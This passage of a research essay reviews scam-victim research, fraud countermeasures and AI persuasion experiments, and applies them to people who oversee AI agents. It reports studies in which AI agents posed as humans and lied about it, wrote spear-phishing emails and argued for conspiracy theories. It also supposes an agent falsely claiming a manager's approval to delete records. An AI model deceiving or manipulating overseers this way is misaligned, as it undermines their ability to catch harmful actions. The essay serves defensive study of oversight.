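These rates could be lower for older people even if they are just as easy to fool, because they may report more of the scams that fail. Suppose 100 young people and 100 older people receive the same scam, and 10 in each group lose money and report it. If 15 other young people report the scam without having lost money, then 10 of the 25 young people who reported it (40%) lost money. If 50 other older people do the same, the figure for older people is 10 of 60 (17%). The FTC mentions this as a possible explanation. Gallup avoided this problem by questioning a random sample.

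Complaints also miss most scams. In Gallup's survey, only 13% of victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement. Gallup estimates losses at $68 billion, based on what victims said they had lost. AARP puts the losses reported to the FTC for 2025 at $15.9 billion, and dividing that by 13% to account for unreported scams gives about $122 billion. People may be more likely to report large losses, which would make the $122 billion figure too high.

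Other estimates differ even more. Older adults reported losing $2.4 billion in 2024, but the FTC thinks they may have lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) uses complaints to the FBI to estimate that people of all ages lost $148.2 billion in 2025. These totals depend so heavily on assumptions about victims who never report that they are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

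Surveys miss victims who never discover the fraud or will not admit to it. Their victim rates also combine how often people encounter scams with how easily they fall for them. If 60% of one group encounter a convincing scam and 10% of those fall for it, 6% of the group become victims. If 30% of another group encounter one and 20% of those fall for it, the rate is also 6%, although the second group is twice as easy to fool. This may explain an apparent conflict over education. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that younger, affluent and college-educated consumers are the most exposed to scams, yet in Gallup's survey people without a degree lost money more often. Graduates may encounter more scams but fall for a smaller share of them.

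### Knowledge can raise the risk

The UK Office of Fair Trading's *The psychology of scams* (2009), by Stephen Lea and colleagues at the University of Exeter, concluded from interviews that victims often know more than average about the subject of the scam. People who played legitimate lotteries seemed more likely to fall for fake ones, and knowledge of shares seemed to raise the risk of falling for investment fraud.

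Lea and colleagues attribute the pattern to overconfidence. Exposure could also explain it, since someone who never buys shares has little reason to answer an offer of shares. Interviews with victims cannot separate the two explanations. In *Profiling Victims of Investment Fraud* (2020), DeLiema, Shadel and Pak compared victims with ordinary investors and found that the victims traded more often and were more likely to buy investments pitched through cold calls, advertisements or free-lunch seminars. That fits the exposure explanation at least as well as overconfidence.

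The Exeter researchers also sent out questionnaires, in which victims reported putting more effort into analysing scams than non-victims did. The two rounds produced 103 and 116 usable replies, and only about a tenth came from victims, so this surprising result depends on roughly two dozen people. A simple explanation is that many non-victims throw a scam letter away after a glance, and only someone who takes the offer seriously has any reason to study it.

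In their largest experiment, the researchers posted 10,000 mock prize letters. Half the recipients saw at once that the letter was part of a research project. The other half first saw what looked like a real prize offer, with the explanation hidden inside. A bigger prize made people who knew it was research say they were more likely to respond, but it made no overall difference among those who saw the offer first. People may therefore be poor at predicting what would tempt them. However, fewer than one in ten recipients sent back a usable reply, and those who did may not be typical.

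In both versions, people who had answered a scam before were more inclined to answer another. The Office of Fair Trading had earlier estimated that a victim had a 30% chance of falling for a second scam within a year. These people were not generally bad at making decisions, and some had successful careers. Lea and colleagues describe them as unusually open to persuasion, or undiscriminating about who persuades them.

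### Temperament, loneliness and bad luck

Monica Whitty's *Do You Love Me?* (2018) compared victims of romance fraud with people who had never lost money to a mass-market scam. The victims tended to be middle-aged, well-educated women. They were also more impulsive, which in this study meant acting rashly when upset and seeking excitement. Gallup found more victims among people without a degree, so the profile evidently depends on the kind of scam.

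The evidence that loneliness makes people fall for scams is weaker than the popularity of this explanation suggests. The Exeter researchers argue that friends and relatives help people control their excitement, and that isolated people lack this protection. But some of the victims they interviewed had hidden the scam from their families, so isolation can be a result of the fraud as well as a cause.

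Surveys have also linked being defrauded to recent misfortunes such as divorce, bereavement and job loss. Someone who faces bankruptcy or needs an operation may find it very hard to question an offer that would solve the problem. However, a survey that asks about both the fraud and the misfortune at once may not show which came first, and losing one's savings to fraud can itself end a marriage.

### Seven principles from staged cons

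Con artists have their own theories about victims. Paul Wilson, a magician and hustler, helped stage several hundred cons on unsuspecting people for the BBC television series *The Real Hustle*. Hidden cameras filmed the victims, who later got their money back. Stajano and Wilson (2009), in *Understanding scam victims*, drew seven principles from these cons:

| Principle | The weakness | A staged example |
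|---|---|---|
| Distraction | People absorbed in one thing overlook others | A job applicant filled in a fake agency's form so carefully that she never questioned the agency |
| Social compliance | People obey apparent authority | A fake policeman told a car buyer to stay in his seat, and he sat there for over 20 minutes while the hustlers left with the car and his money |
| Herd | People relax when others seem to take the same risk | Accomplices pretended to win at a street card game |
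| Dishonesty | Victims who tried to cheat are reluctant to complain | People paid £200 for a gadget that supposedly added free credit to London travel cards |
| Deception | People take strangers and objects for what they seem | A fake cash machine collected the details of 25 cards in a couple of hours |
| Need and greed | A strong desire makes an offer hard to question | A lottery ticket supposedly worth £2,800 turned out, after a phone call, to be "worth" over £100,000 |
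| Time | People in a hurry reason less | A barman quickly bought a £5 ring from a customer who had "found" it, because its owner had promised a £200 reward |

These are a practitioner's generalisations, and the cons were not controlled experiments. A single con usually combined several principles, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The programme also favoured successful cons. When a woman who worked with the police to help fraud victims refused to give the fake recruitment agency her details, the producer cut her from the episode. Other evidence for some of the principles is only suggestive. PYMNTS reports that nearly two-thirds of scam victims send money within 24 hours, which fits the time principle but doesn't show that waiting would have saved them.

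Three-card monte, a street card game, shows how a little knowledge can hurt. Players try to follow one card as the operator moves three around. Many people know he uses sleight of hand and think that knowledge will help them beat him. An accomplice then bends a corner of the winning card while the operator looks away, and the player bets heavily on the bent card. But a skilled operator can straighten that corner and bend another card's. Wilson has seen players lose thousands of dollars this way. They understood the trick but didn't realize that nearly everyone around the table worked for the operator, which was the larger deception.

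### Trust as the default

Many of these victims simply believed what someone told them. Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in 2014, holds that people normally accept a message as honest without considering whether it might be false. They do so until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction or a warning from someone else. This habit usually serves people well because most messages are honest.

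Even when people ask whether someone is lying, they are bad at telling. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, a 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo, combined experiments with more than 24,000 judges, who were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths and 47% of lies. The judges mostly watched or listened to strangers and had no facts to check, so people with access to records should do better.

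When lies are rare, believing everyone is more accurate than trying to spot lies. These judges correctly identify 61% of truths and 47% of lies, so if half of all statements are lies, they will be right (61 + 47) ÷ 2 = 54% of the time. If only 2% are lies, they will be right 0.98 × 61 + 0.02 × 47 ≈ 61% of the time, while someone who believes everything will be right 98% of the time but miss every lie. Similarly, an overseer who approves everything from a mostly reliable AI system can have an excellent record until the system produces something harmful.

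### Why implausible messages can pay

Many scammers send messages nobody should believe, which seems odd if people trust by default. In the "Nigerian" scam, an email offers a share of a fortune to anyone who helps move it abroad, and the scammer then asks for one fee after another. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) argued that naming Nigeria may make the scam more profitable, even though the story is notorious.

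Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the correspondence with each person who replies takes work. Most of that work is wasted if the person becomes suspicious before paying. A ridiculous email drives away the sceptics at the start. Herley's formula for the expected profit per person who receives the email is:

profit = (d × t × G) − ((1 − d) × f × C)

Here *d* is the share of people who would eventually pay, whom Herley calls viable. The scammer pursues a share *t* of them, for a net gain of *G* each, and a share *f* of everyone else, at a cost of *C* each.

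Suppose one person in 1,000 is viable, a success brings in $2,000, and each failed pursuit costs $20. A plausible email draws replies from 80% of viable people and 10% of the rest. An implausible one draws replies from only 40% of viable people, but from just 0.5% of the rest. The scammer pursues everyone who replies. For the plausible email, the profit per recipient is:

(0.001 × 0.8 × $2,000) − (0.999 × 0.1 × $20) = $1.60 − $2.00 = −$0.40

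The table repeats the calculation for both emails, and then for a scammer who has cut the cost of a failed pursuit to 20 cents by automating the correspondence:

| Email | Profit per recipient if a failed pursuit costs $20 | If it costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | −$0.40 | $1.58 |
| Implausible | $0.70 | $0.80 |

When labour is expensive, the implausible email makes a profit and the plausible one loses money. With these numbers, the plausible email becomes the more profitable of the two once a failed pursuit costs less than about $8.40, and it earns about twice as much as the other when labour is cheap. A scammer who switches to it gets 800 victims per million recipients instead of 400, and the extra 400 are people the implausible email would have put off. Cheap automation could therefore bring in victims who are more sceptical than those scammers have found worth pursuing until now.

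These numbers are invented, and Herley's explanation is untested. He found that 51% of the scam emails in one collection named Nigeria. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners might send most of these emails and earn very little from them. His point about costs is more secure because it follows from the arithmetic, whatever scammers' reason for mentioning Nigeria.

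Scammers do filter their targets in other ways. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations, many of them trafficked and forced to take part. In this scam, a stranger builds a friendship or romance by text message over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake investment. Workers had to find out a target's job, family background, hobbies and investment experience in the first few conversations. They dropped people who had little money or persistent doubts, and kept those who seemed lonely and trusting. If lonely people are common among the victims, this is partly because scammers select them.

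### Scams run by AI

Experiments have already tested AI on two parts of this work, the first message and the long conversation. Phishing emails imitate a trustworthy sender to make people click a link or reveal a password. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on emails that GPT had written, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people had designed using a set of rules about human biases. A year later the gap had gone. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reported these results:

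| Who wrote the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam emails from online databases | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human help | 56% |

The AI also researched the recipients online, and found accurate and useful information in 88% of cases. The experiment had only 101 participants across the four groups, so the near-identical scores don't show that AI and experts are exactly equal. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be luck, but it comes from comparing generic emails with personal ones, and people who click don't necessarily go on to lose anything. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence that AI can exploit people's readiness to trust a message that seems meant for them.

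Gressel and colleagues tested the long conversation in a week-long trial with 22 people, most of them from a university community. Each participant exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, believing both were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that added typing errors, waited before replying and sometimes started conversations. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

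The AI persuaded 10 participants (46%) to install its app, and the human partners persuaded 4 (18%). Participants also gave the AI higher trust scores. These results are promising for a small trial, but the AI recommended a productivity tool and the humans recommended a puzzle game, and the tool may have been more appealing. The human partners took part as one of their normal work duties and lacked a real scammer's experience. They may also have put in less effort than the AI, which was always available and received most of the participants' messages. Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

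The conversations fit truth-default theory well. Some participants wondered whether the AI was human, and nearly all of them decided that it was. When it forgot someone's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the person accepted that. One participant asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its messages, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects. Participants had seen the clues but had no reason to put them together until the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, and then 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one.

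Asking a chatbot directly whether it is an AI is a poor test. The researchers instructed three leading models of the time to keep up a human persona, then asked them questions such as "Are you a bot?" None of the models admitted to being an AI in any trial.

When the interviews ended in 2025, scam operations had not yet handed the whole job to AI. All 34 insiders questioned about AI said ChatGPT was part of their daily work, mainly for translating, polishing and drafting messages. But they said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for an AI to run the conversations. In the division the researchers mapped most closely, 87% of the staff did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust, which is also the part AI did well in the trial. Only senior staff made the final request for money.

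### Attachment to a chatbot

Romance-baiting works because victims become attached to someone, and people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is one. AISI followed people for four weeks as they talked to chatbots that sought a relationship with them to varying degrees. The participants came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less. Gausen reports that attachment was strongest when the chatbot was only moderately relationship-seeking, so a warm AI may be more effective than an effusive one.

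This suggests that attachment may not be a problem only for lonely people with companion apps, since many people would want moderate warmth from an assistant at work. But the study measured only attachment, not whether attached people became more willing to approve something they should have refused. In the romance-baiting trial, the AI gained both more trust and more compliance, which suggests a link, but the trial can't show that one caused the other.

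### How far this applies to overseers

None of this research tested trained, paid overseers, and we can infer little about them from the demographic profiles, because employers, not scammers, select them. An overseer who approves code has no lottery prize to hope for and usually no reason to hide the decision from colleagues.

The circumstances of fraud apply to AI oversight better than the profiles of victims do. One woman told Gallup about her father, who received an email on the day he was issuing his company's payroll. It appeared to come from an employee and asked him to send their pay to a different account. He was busy, so he made the change at once. He was doing a familiar task at work, and the request looked routine. A developer approving an AI agent's fiftieth command is in much the same position.

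Professional training does not necessarily help. Stajano and Wilson cite Kevin Mitnick, a convicted hacker turned security consultant, who once posed as a law enforcement officer and persuaded a police clerk to look up confidential records for him. Mitnick thought the police and the military were especially easy to deceive because their training teaches them not to question a higher rank. His evidence is a personal story, but the same could happen in an office if an AI system says a manager has already agreed to something. In one staged con, a fraudster posing as a delivery worker had a shop assistant phone the boss, then spoke to him herself and got him to agree to accept a parcel. After he hung up, she kept talking into the dead line, pretended he had also agreed to a £60 delivery charge, and got the money from the till.

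The simplest protection against a scam letter is to throw it away unread, but overseers can't do the same because their job is to read what the AI produces. Questioning the AI may not help either. A woman who lost money to a fake veterinary clinic told Gallup, "Every question I asked, they had the perfect answer". A language model can produce such answers indefinitely. Her husband exposed the fraud by calling the police, who had no connection with the supposed clinic.

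A check gives little protection if the deceiver supplies it. In another staged con, a hustler dressed as a policeman gave a barman a pen that would supposedly write in green only on genuine banknotes. It was an ordinary green marker. When an accomplice came in with three forged £20 notes, the barman carefully tested each one, saw green ink and gave her £60 in real money.

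## What has stopped scams: delays, callbacks, warnings and training

Being careful did not help the barman with the green pen. Some measures against fraud try to make people more careful, and others change what has to happen before money moves. Large randomised trials of training have had mostly discouraging results. The evidence on payment procedures is less rigorous, but some procedures can work even when the victim suspects nothing.

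### Phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show anyone who clicks the link a page explaining the mistake. This is called embedded training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested it for eight months on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. They randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups received different kinds of training, and the fifth saw only an error page when they clicked.

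The trained groups' failure rate was on average only 1.7 percentage points lower. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. About 10% of staff clicked in the first month, and 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth. A patient attacker could therefore expect to fool most of the staff.

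Staff completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later than people who received one but did not finish it. Those who finished may already have been more careful, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who completed a non-interactive lesson showed no such benefit.

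Staff also had to take a general security course every year. How recently they had taken it made no significant difference to how often they clicked, although recent takers should have clicked less if the course worked and then wore off. Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's scores on security quizzes had returned to their old level four or five months after training, and one in which the improvement was gone after a month.

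*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reported an even worse result for training. Over 15 months, more than 14,000 employees of a large company each received eight fake phishing emails. Half of them saw an optional training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half. Of the employees who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe. The researchers suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security, but questionnaire answers cannot establish this.

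A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), again found signs of overconfidence, and rewards did not help. According to Ho and colleagues, training slightly reduced failures this time, but so did an email that only warned of consequences for failing again. Training may therefore help mainly by reminding people that phishing exists.

### A three-minute lesson on investment fraud

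Education can have a large effect at first. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, randomly assigned 1,976 US adults to watch a three-minute video about fraudsters' sales techniques, read the same information, or receive no lesson. Participants then rated how likely they would be to invest in several offers, from 1 to 10. Half of those who had a lesson received a reminder three months later, in the format they had not yet seen. These are the average ratings for the fraudulent offers:

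| When | No lesson | Lesson only | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the lesson | 5.4 | 3.0 (text), 3.2 (video) | – |
| Six months later | 5.8 | 5.6 (text), 5.7 (video) | 5.2 |

At first, the lesson cut interest in fraudulent offers by about 40%. Six months later, the effect had disappeared in people who got no reminder, and those who got one were only about 9.5% less interested than people who had never had a lesson. The reminder mainly helped people who already understood finance. Every group was still more interested in the fraudulent offers than in the legitimate ones.

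Nobody in this experiment risked any money, so the ratings may not match what people would do with their savings. The lesson had a clear advantage over general suspicion because it reduced interest in a legitimate offer only slightly at first, and not measurably after six months. An overseer who became suspicious of everything an AI system produced would catch more bad work but also reject more good work.

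### Warnings and a report button

Warnings did much better than training in the experiment by Lain and colleagues. For some employees, each fake phishing email carried a notice that it looked suspicious. Employees without a notice clicked 3,964 times, those with a short notice 1,427 times, and those with a longer one listing the reasons 1,289 times. The difference between the two notices was not significant. A warning appears when employees are deciding what to do, so they don't have to remember a lesson from months ago.

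However, the experimenters knew which emails were fake, so they could put a notice on every one. A real filter misses some phishing emails and flags some harmless ones. People can also click despite a warning, and a persuasive sender can give them a reason to.

The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. The company could then block the email for everyone else. In five months, reports from staff pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns, with 28,830 emails in total. Reporting works even if most employees are fooled, because only a few have to notice the scam.

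Only 68% of the reports were accurate, but an automatic filter sorted most of them, so the IT department had to check only about 1.5 emails a day by hand. Similarly, a company could let any developer who distrusts an AI agent's command suspend it for all the company's developers until someone has examined it. That would help against an attack repeated on many overseers, but not one aimed at a single person.

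### Checks on payments

Training and warnings matter most before a victim is convinced. Victims made the payment themselves in 80.8% of reported scams in Singapore, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). A stronger password doesn't protect these victims, but a bank can still check the payment.

**Checking the payee's name.** British banks compare the name that a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and warn the customer if the two differ. Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has extended this service to over 99% of the firms that use Faster Payments, the country's instant transfer system. Vixio, a regulatory news service, reports that the regulator credited the check with reducing misdirected payments and preventing an even larger rise in scams, but thought it would not be enough alone. A matching name does not show that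 the account's owner is honest, and a fraudster can prepare the victim for a mismatch by inventing a reason for it.

Checking the recipient's name doesn't help if the fraudster can choose it. Singapore's PayNow service let people display a nickname to anyone paying them, and scammers used nicknames to pose as legitimate organisations. Banks withdrew the feature for retail customers in June 2026.

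**Holding suspicious payments.** A delay gives the victim time to reconsider and others time to step in. Singapore's main retail banks impose a cooling period after a customer raises a transfer limit or changes contact details. Since October 2025, they have also blocked or held payments that would drain much of a large balance. In the first half of 2026, scam losses in Singapore were S$410.6 million, 17.9% lower than a year earlier. But the police, banks and online platforms also introduced many other measures, so it is impossible to say how much the holds contributed.

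**Branch staff calling the police.** Under Britain's Banking Protocol, bank staff learn to recognise customers who may be about to pay a fraudster and alert the local police, who can intervene. According to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*, this prevented £54.7 million of fraudulent branch transfers that year. Victims who were tricked into making transfers themselves lost £459.7 million in the same year. The £54.7 million figure assumes that the payments would otherwise have gone through, which seems reasonable when the customer is at the counter. But most people no longer pay at a counter, and efforts to extend the scheme to telephone and online banking appeared to have stalled.

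**Calling back on a known number.** If a supplier emails to say that its bank details have changed, the customer calls the supplier on a number from an old contract or invoice. If the email is fraudulent, any number in it would reach the fraudster. The evidence for callbacks comes mainly from individual cases. The Singapore police report that companies often discover such a fraud when they check with the real supplier, or when the supplier complains of late payment. Calling before they paid could have prevented the fraud. These scams cost businesses in Singapore S$57.3 million in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier.

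**Approval by two people.** One employee prepares a payment and another must approve it before the bank will send it. This stops a deceived or dishonest employee from paying alone. It adds little protection if the second person sees only what the first was shown, or assumes that the first has already checked.

Britain has also tried to give banks a stronger reason to make these checks. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 each. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, which the regulator commissioned, estimates that the requirement cut losses over Faster Payments by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The evaluation did not cover name checks or the law on delaying payments, so it isn't evidence that either works.

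UK Finance (2026), which represents the banks, says reimbursement "is not stopping the fraud". Seers reported for Reuters that, by UK Finance members' figures, losses rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. This rise may be compatible with the evaluation's finding, since losses could have risen even further without the rule, and the evaluation covered only one payment system. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, because the regulator made the rule and the banks pay for it.

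### When the victim refuses to believe it

Some victims keep paying after the police have told them they are being defrauded. Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets the police order banks to restrict such a person's accounts. An officer must reasonably believe that the person will send money to a scammer, or withdraw or borrow money for one, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). Fintech News Singapore adds that officers consider whether the person still believes the scammer, and must first explore other approaches, such as involving relatives or counsellors.

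An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times. The person can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, but the order stays in force during the appeal, as the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners explains.

One objection to the law is that adults are entitled to take foolish risks with their own money. The police can also be wrong, and a customer who isn't being scammed would then need their permission to spend. Defenders of the law can reply that a deceived person is not getting what they chose. Someone who sends their savings to a "police safe account" wants to protect the money, and the order does protect it. This reply is persuasive when the police are sure of the facts, but weaker when someone knows that an investment might be a fraud and wants to gamble on it anyway.

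So far, the police have rarely used the power. They had issued 18 orders by the end of June 2026, while Singapore recorded 16,821 scam cases in the first half of that year alone. In a parliamentary answer, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), the home affairs minister gave details of the first 12. One had ended because the person was no longer at risk, two had run for the maximum time, and nine were still in force. The police had approved requests from ten of the 12 people to withdraw money for daily expenses. The minister did not say whether the two people whose orders had run out still believed the scammer. The government decided not to prioritise milder restrictions, such as transaction limits, because banks would have to change their systems significantly.

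Customers can avoid much of this conflict by restricting their own accounts before a scammer is pressing them to pay. About 589,000 people in Singapore have used a service called Money Lock to set aside nearly S$49 billion in savings that nobody can transfer digitally.

The objection is weaker for restrictions on an overseer at work. The overseer doesn't own the company's code or money, so the company can require another person's agreement without overriding anyone's right to run their own life.

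### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the company's UK-based chief financial officer, that mentioned a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, according to ABC 17 News' *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call*. He put his doubts aside after joining a video call where the other people looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised.

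Everyone else on the call was a fake, made by criminals who had used AI to copy the faces and voices of real staff from public videos. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator, describes the meeting as pre-recorded, with no real interaction. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the employee was asked only to introduce himself briefly. The fake executive gave instructions, ended the meeting abruptly and sent further instructions by instant message.

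The South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The transfers totalled about US$25.6 million. He discovered the fraud only when he contacted headquarters. The criminals had not broken into any of Arup's internal systems.

Nobody can rerun the fraud with different checks in place, but the known facts suggest how each would have fared:

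| Check | Would it have stopped the fraud? |
|---|---|
| Training to recognise phishing | Probably not. He did suspect the message, until the call reassured him. |
| Asking the executive to turn his head or answer a question | Probably, because a recording cannot respond. A live fake might pass. |
| Checking the payee's name | Probably not. The fraudsters could supply the right name for each account. |
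| Holding each payment for a day | Not by itself. He remained convinced for at least a week. |
| Approval by a colleague in Hong Kong | Doubtful. The false executive had contacted other staff there, and they were taken in too. |
| Approval by someone at headquarters | Probably, if that person asked the real executive and did not rely on the employee's account. |
| Replying to the message or calling a number in it | No. The fraudsters would have answered. |
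| Calling the executive on a number from the company directory | Almost certainly. The real executive knew nothing about the transfers. |

Hong Kong's police recommend agreeing on a code word in advance, according to IFEC (2025), a Hong Kong investor education body. This could also have worked, but the employee would have had to ask for the code word, and the fraudsters discouraged interruptions by posing as busy senior executives.

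The case shows that AI can fake the evidence people use to recognise one another. People planned the fraud and the video was a recording, so it is not an example of an AI persuading anyone in conversation.

### Why some checks survive a convinced victim

By the time the Arup employee started paying, he believed his instructions were real. An optional callback would have depended on doubts he no longer had, so the company would have had to require one and hold each payment until someone confirmed it. A name check can reveal a mismatch, but it doesn't protect a convinced customer who can dismiss the warning and pay.

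The confirmation must also come from a source the deceiver does not control. Two approvers who watched the same fake meeting provide only one check, even if both are honest and attentive. A stranger at headquarters who could reach the real executive would provide a second, even if they were no more perceptive than the employee. For the same reason, people who judge AI output may do better to record a first judgement independently.

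The same reasoning suggests a safeguard for overseers. Suppose an AI agent reports that a manager has agreed to delete some customer records. If the system deletes nothing until the manager confirms from their own account, the records are safe even when the overseer believes the agent. An agent could defeat this safeguard if it had access to the manager's account or had misled the manager too. The inference from payment fraud to AI agents is fairly strong here, because the protection depends on who controls the confirmation, not on how the deceiver persuades people.

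These checks take time, and most of the people they delay are honest. Suppose 100 of every million payments are fraudulent, and a bank's filter flags 90 of them along with 1% of the legitimate payments. It will flag 9,999 legitimate payments, so fewer than one warning in 100 will be about a real fraud. Customers who dismiss every warning will nearly always be right, and they will learn to dismiss warnings without reading them. Anthropic's testers may have developed a similar habit when they approved one harmless request after another.

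A compulsory check avoids that habit only if people carry it out, which is easier when the check is rare. A company might require a callback only for large payments to an account it has never paid before. If the five accounts in the Arup fraud were new to the company, this rule would have required at most five calls, and the first would probably have ended the fraud.

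## How persuasive AI is, in experiments and in ordinary use

The criminals in the Arup fraud used AI to imitate people, but language models can also change minds by argument. In experiments, the models now do this better than expert humans. Covert persuasion in ordinary use has had much weaker effects, and researchers disagree about which result is a better guide to the danger.

### AI against champion debaters

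*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They talked to either a human or one of several leading AI models, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

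The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best in most groups won up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
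| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points overall, and slightly more in the experiment with the coached debaters. Of the participants who opposed a policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

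For the coaching, the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read the instructions it had been given, and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but they improved by only 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance.

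Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made much more difference. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

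In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7p compared with the control group, while AI increased it by about 21p. The donations were real but very small, and people may be harder to persuade when more money is at stake.

The effects had faded five to ten months later. Among those who answered a follow-up survey, AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

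### More claims than people can check

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues investigated what makes a model persuasive. More than 42,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models, and their opinions moved by about 10 points on average, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Model size and tailoring to personal data mattered less. The models that included the most facts in their answers were the most persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

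The contest with the debaters fits this explanation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. A correlation across 13 groups can't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, and the slowdown changed the speed, length and content of the messages at the same time.

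Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. They also had little time to check. Looking up 37 claims at one minute each would take more than twice as long as the whole conversation.

Earlier models were also more persuasive than people partly because they wrote more. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader. The humans were better at asking questions to learn about the other person, but GPT-4 was still more persuasive.

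### Does the truth have an advantage?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. In his view, they judge new claims by what they already know and by the quality of the argument, which helps explain why propaganda and advertising often achieve so little. If he is right, it should be easier for AI to persuade people of true claims than false ones, because true claims have better evidence.

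Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with an AI that the researchers had told to argue either for it or against it. A fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. In the first three experiments, belief changed as follows on a scale from 0 to 100:

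| AI model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI promoted conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them. In the first experiment, participants rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger. Refuting was more effective only at producing the largest changes of mind. When the AI argued against their theory, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

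Mercier's defenders could fairly reply that these participants were not gullible, since they had chosen theories they knew little about and changed their minds in response to apparently good evidence. But an overseer who responds just as sensibly to invented evidence may still approve the wrong thing.

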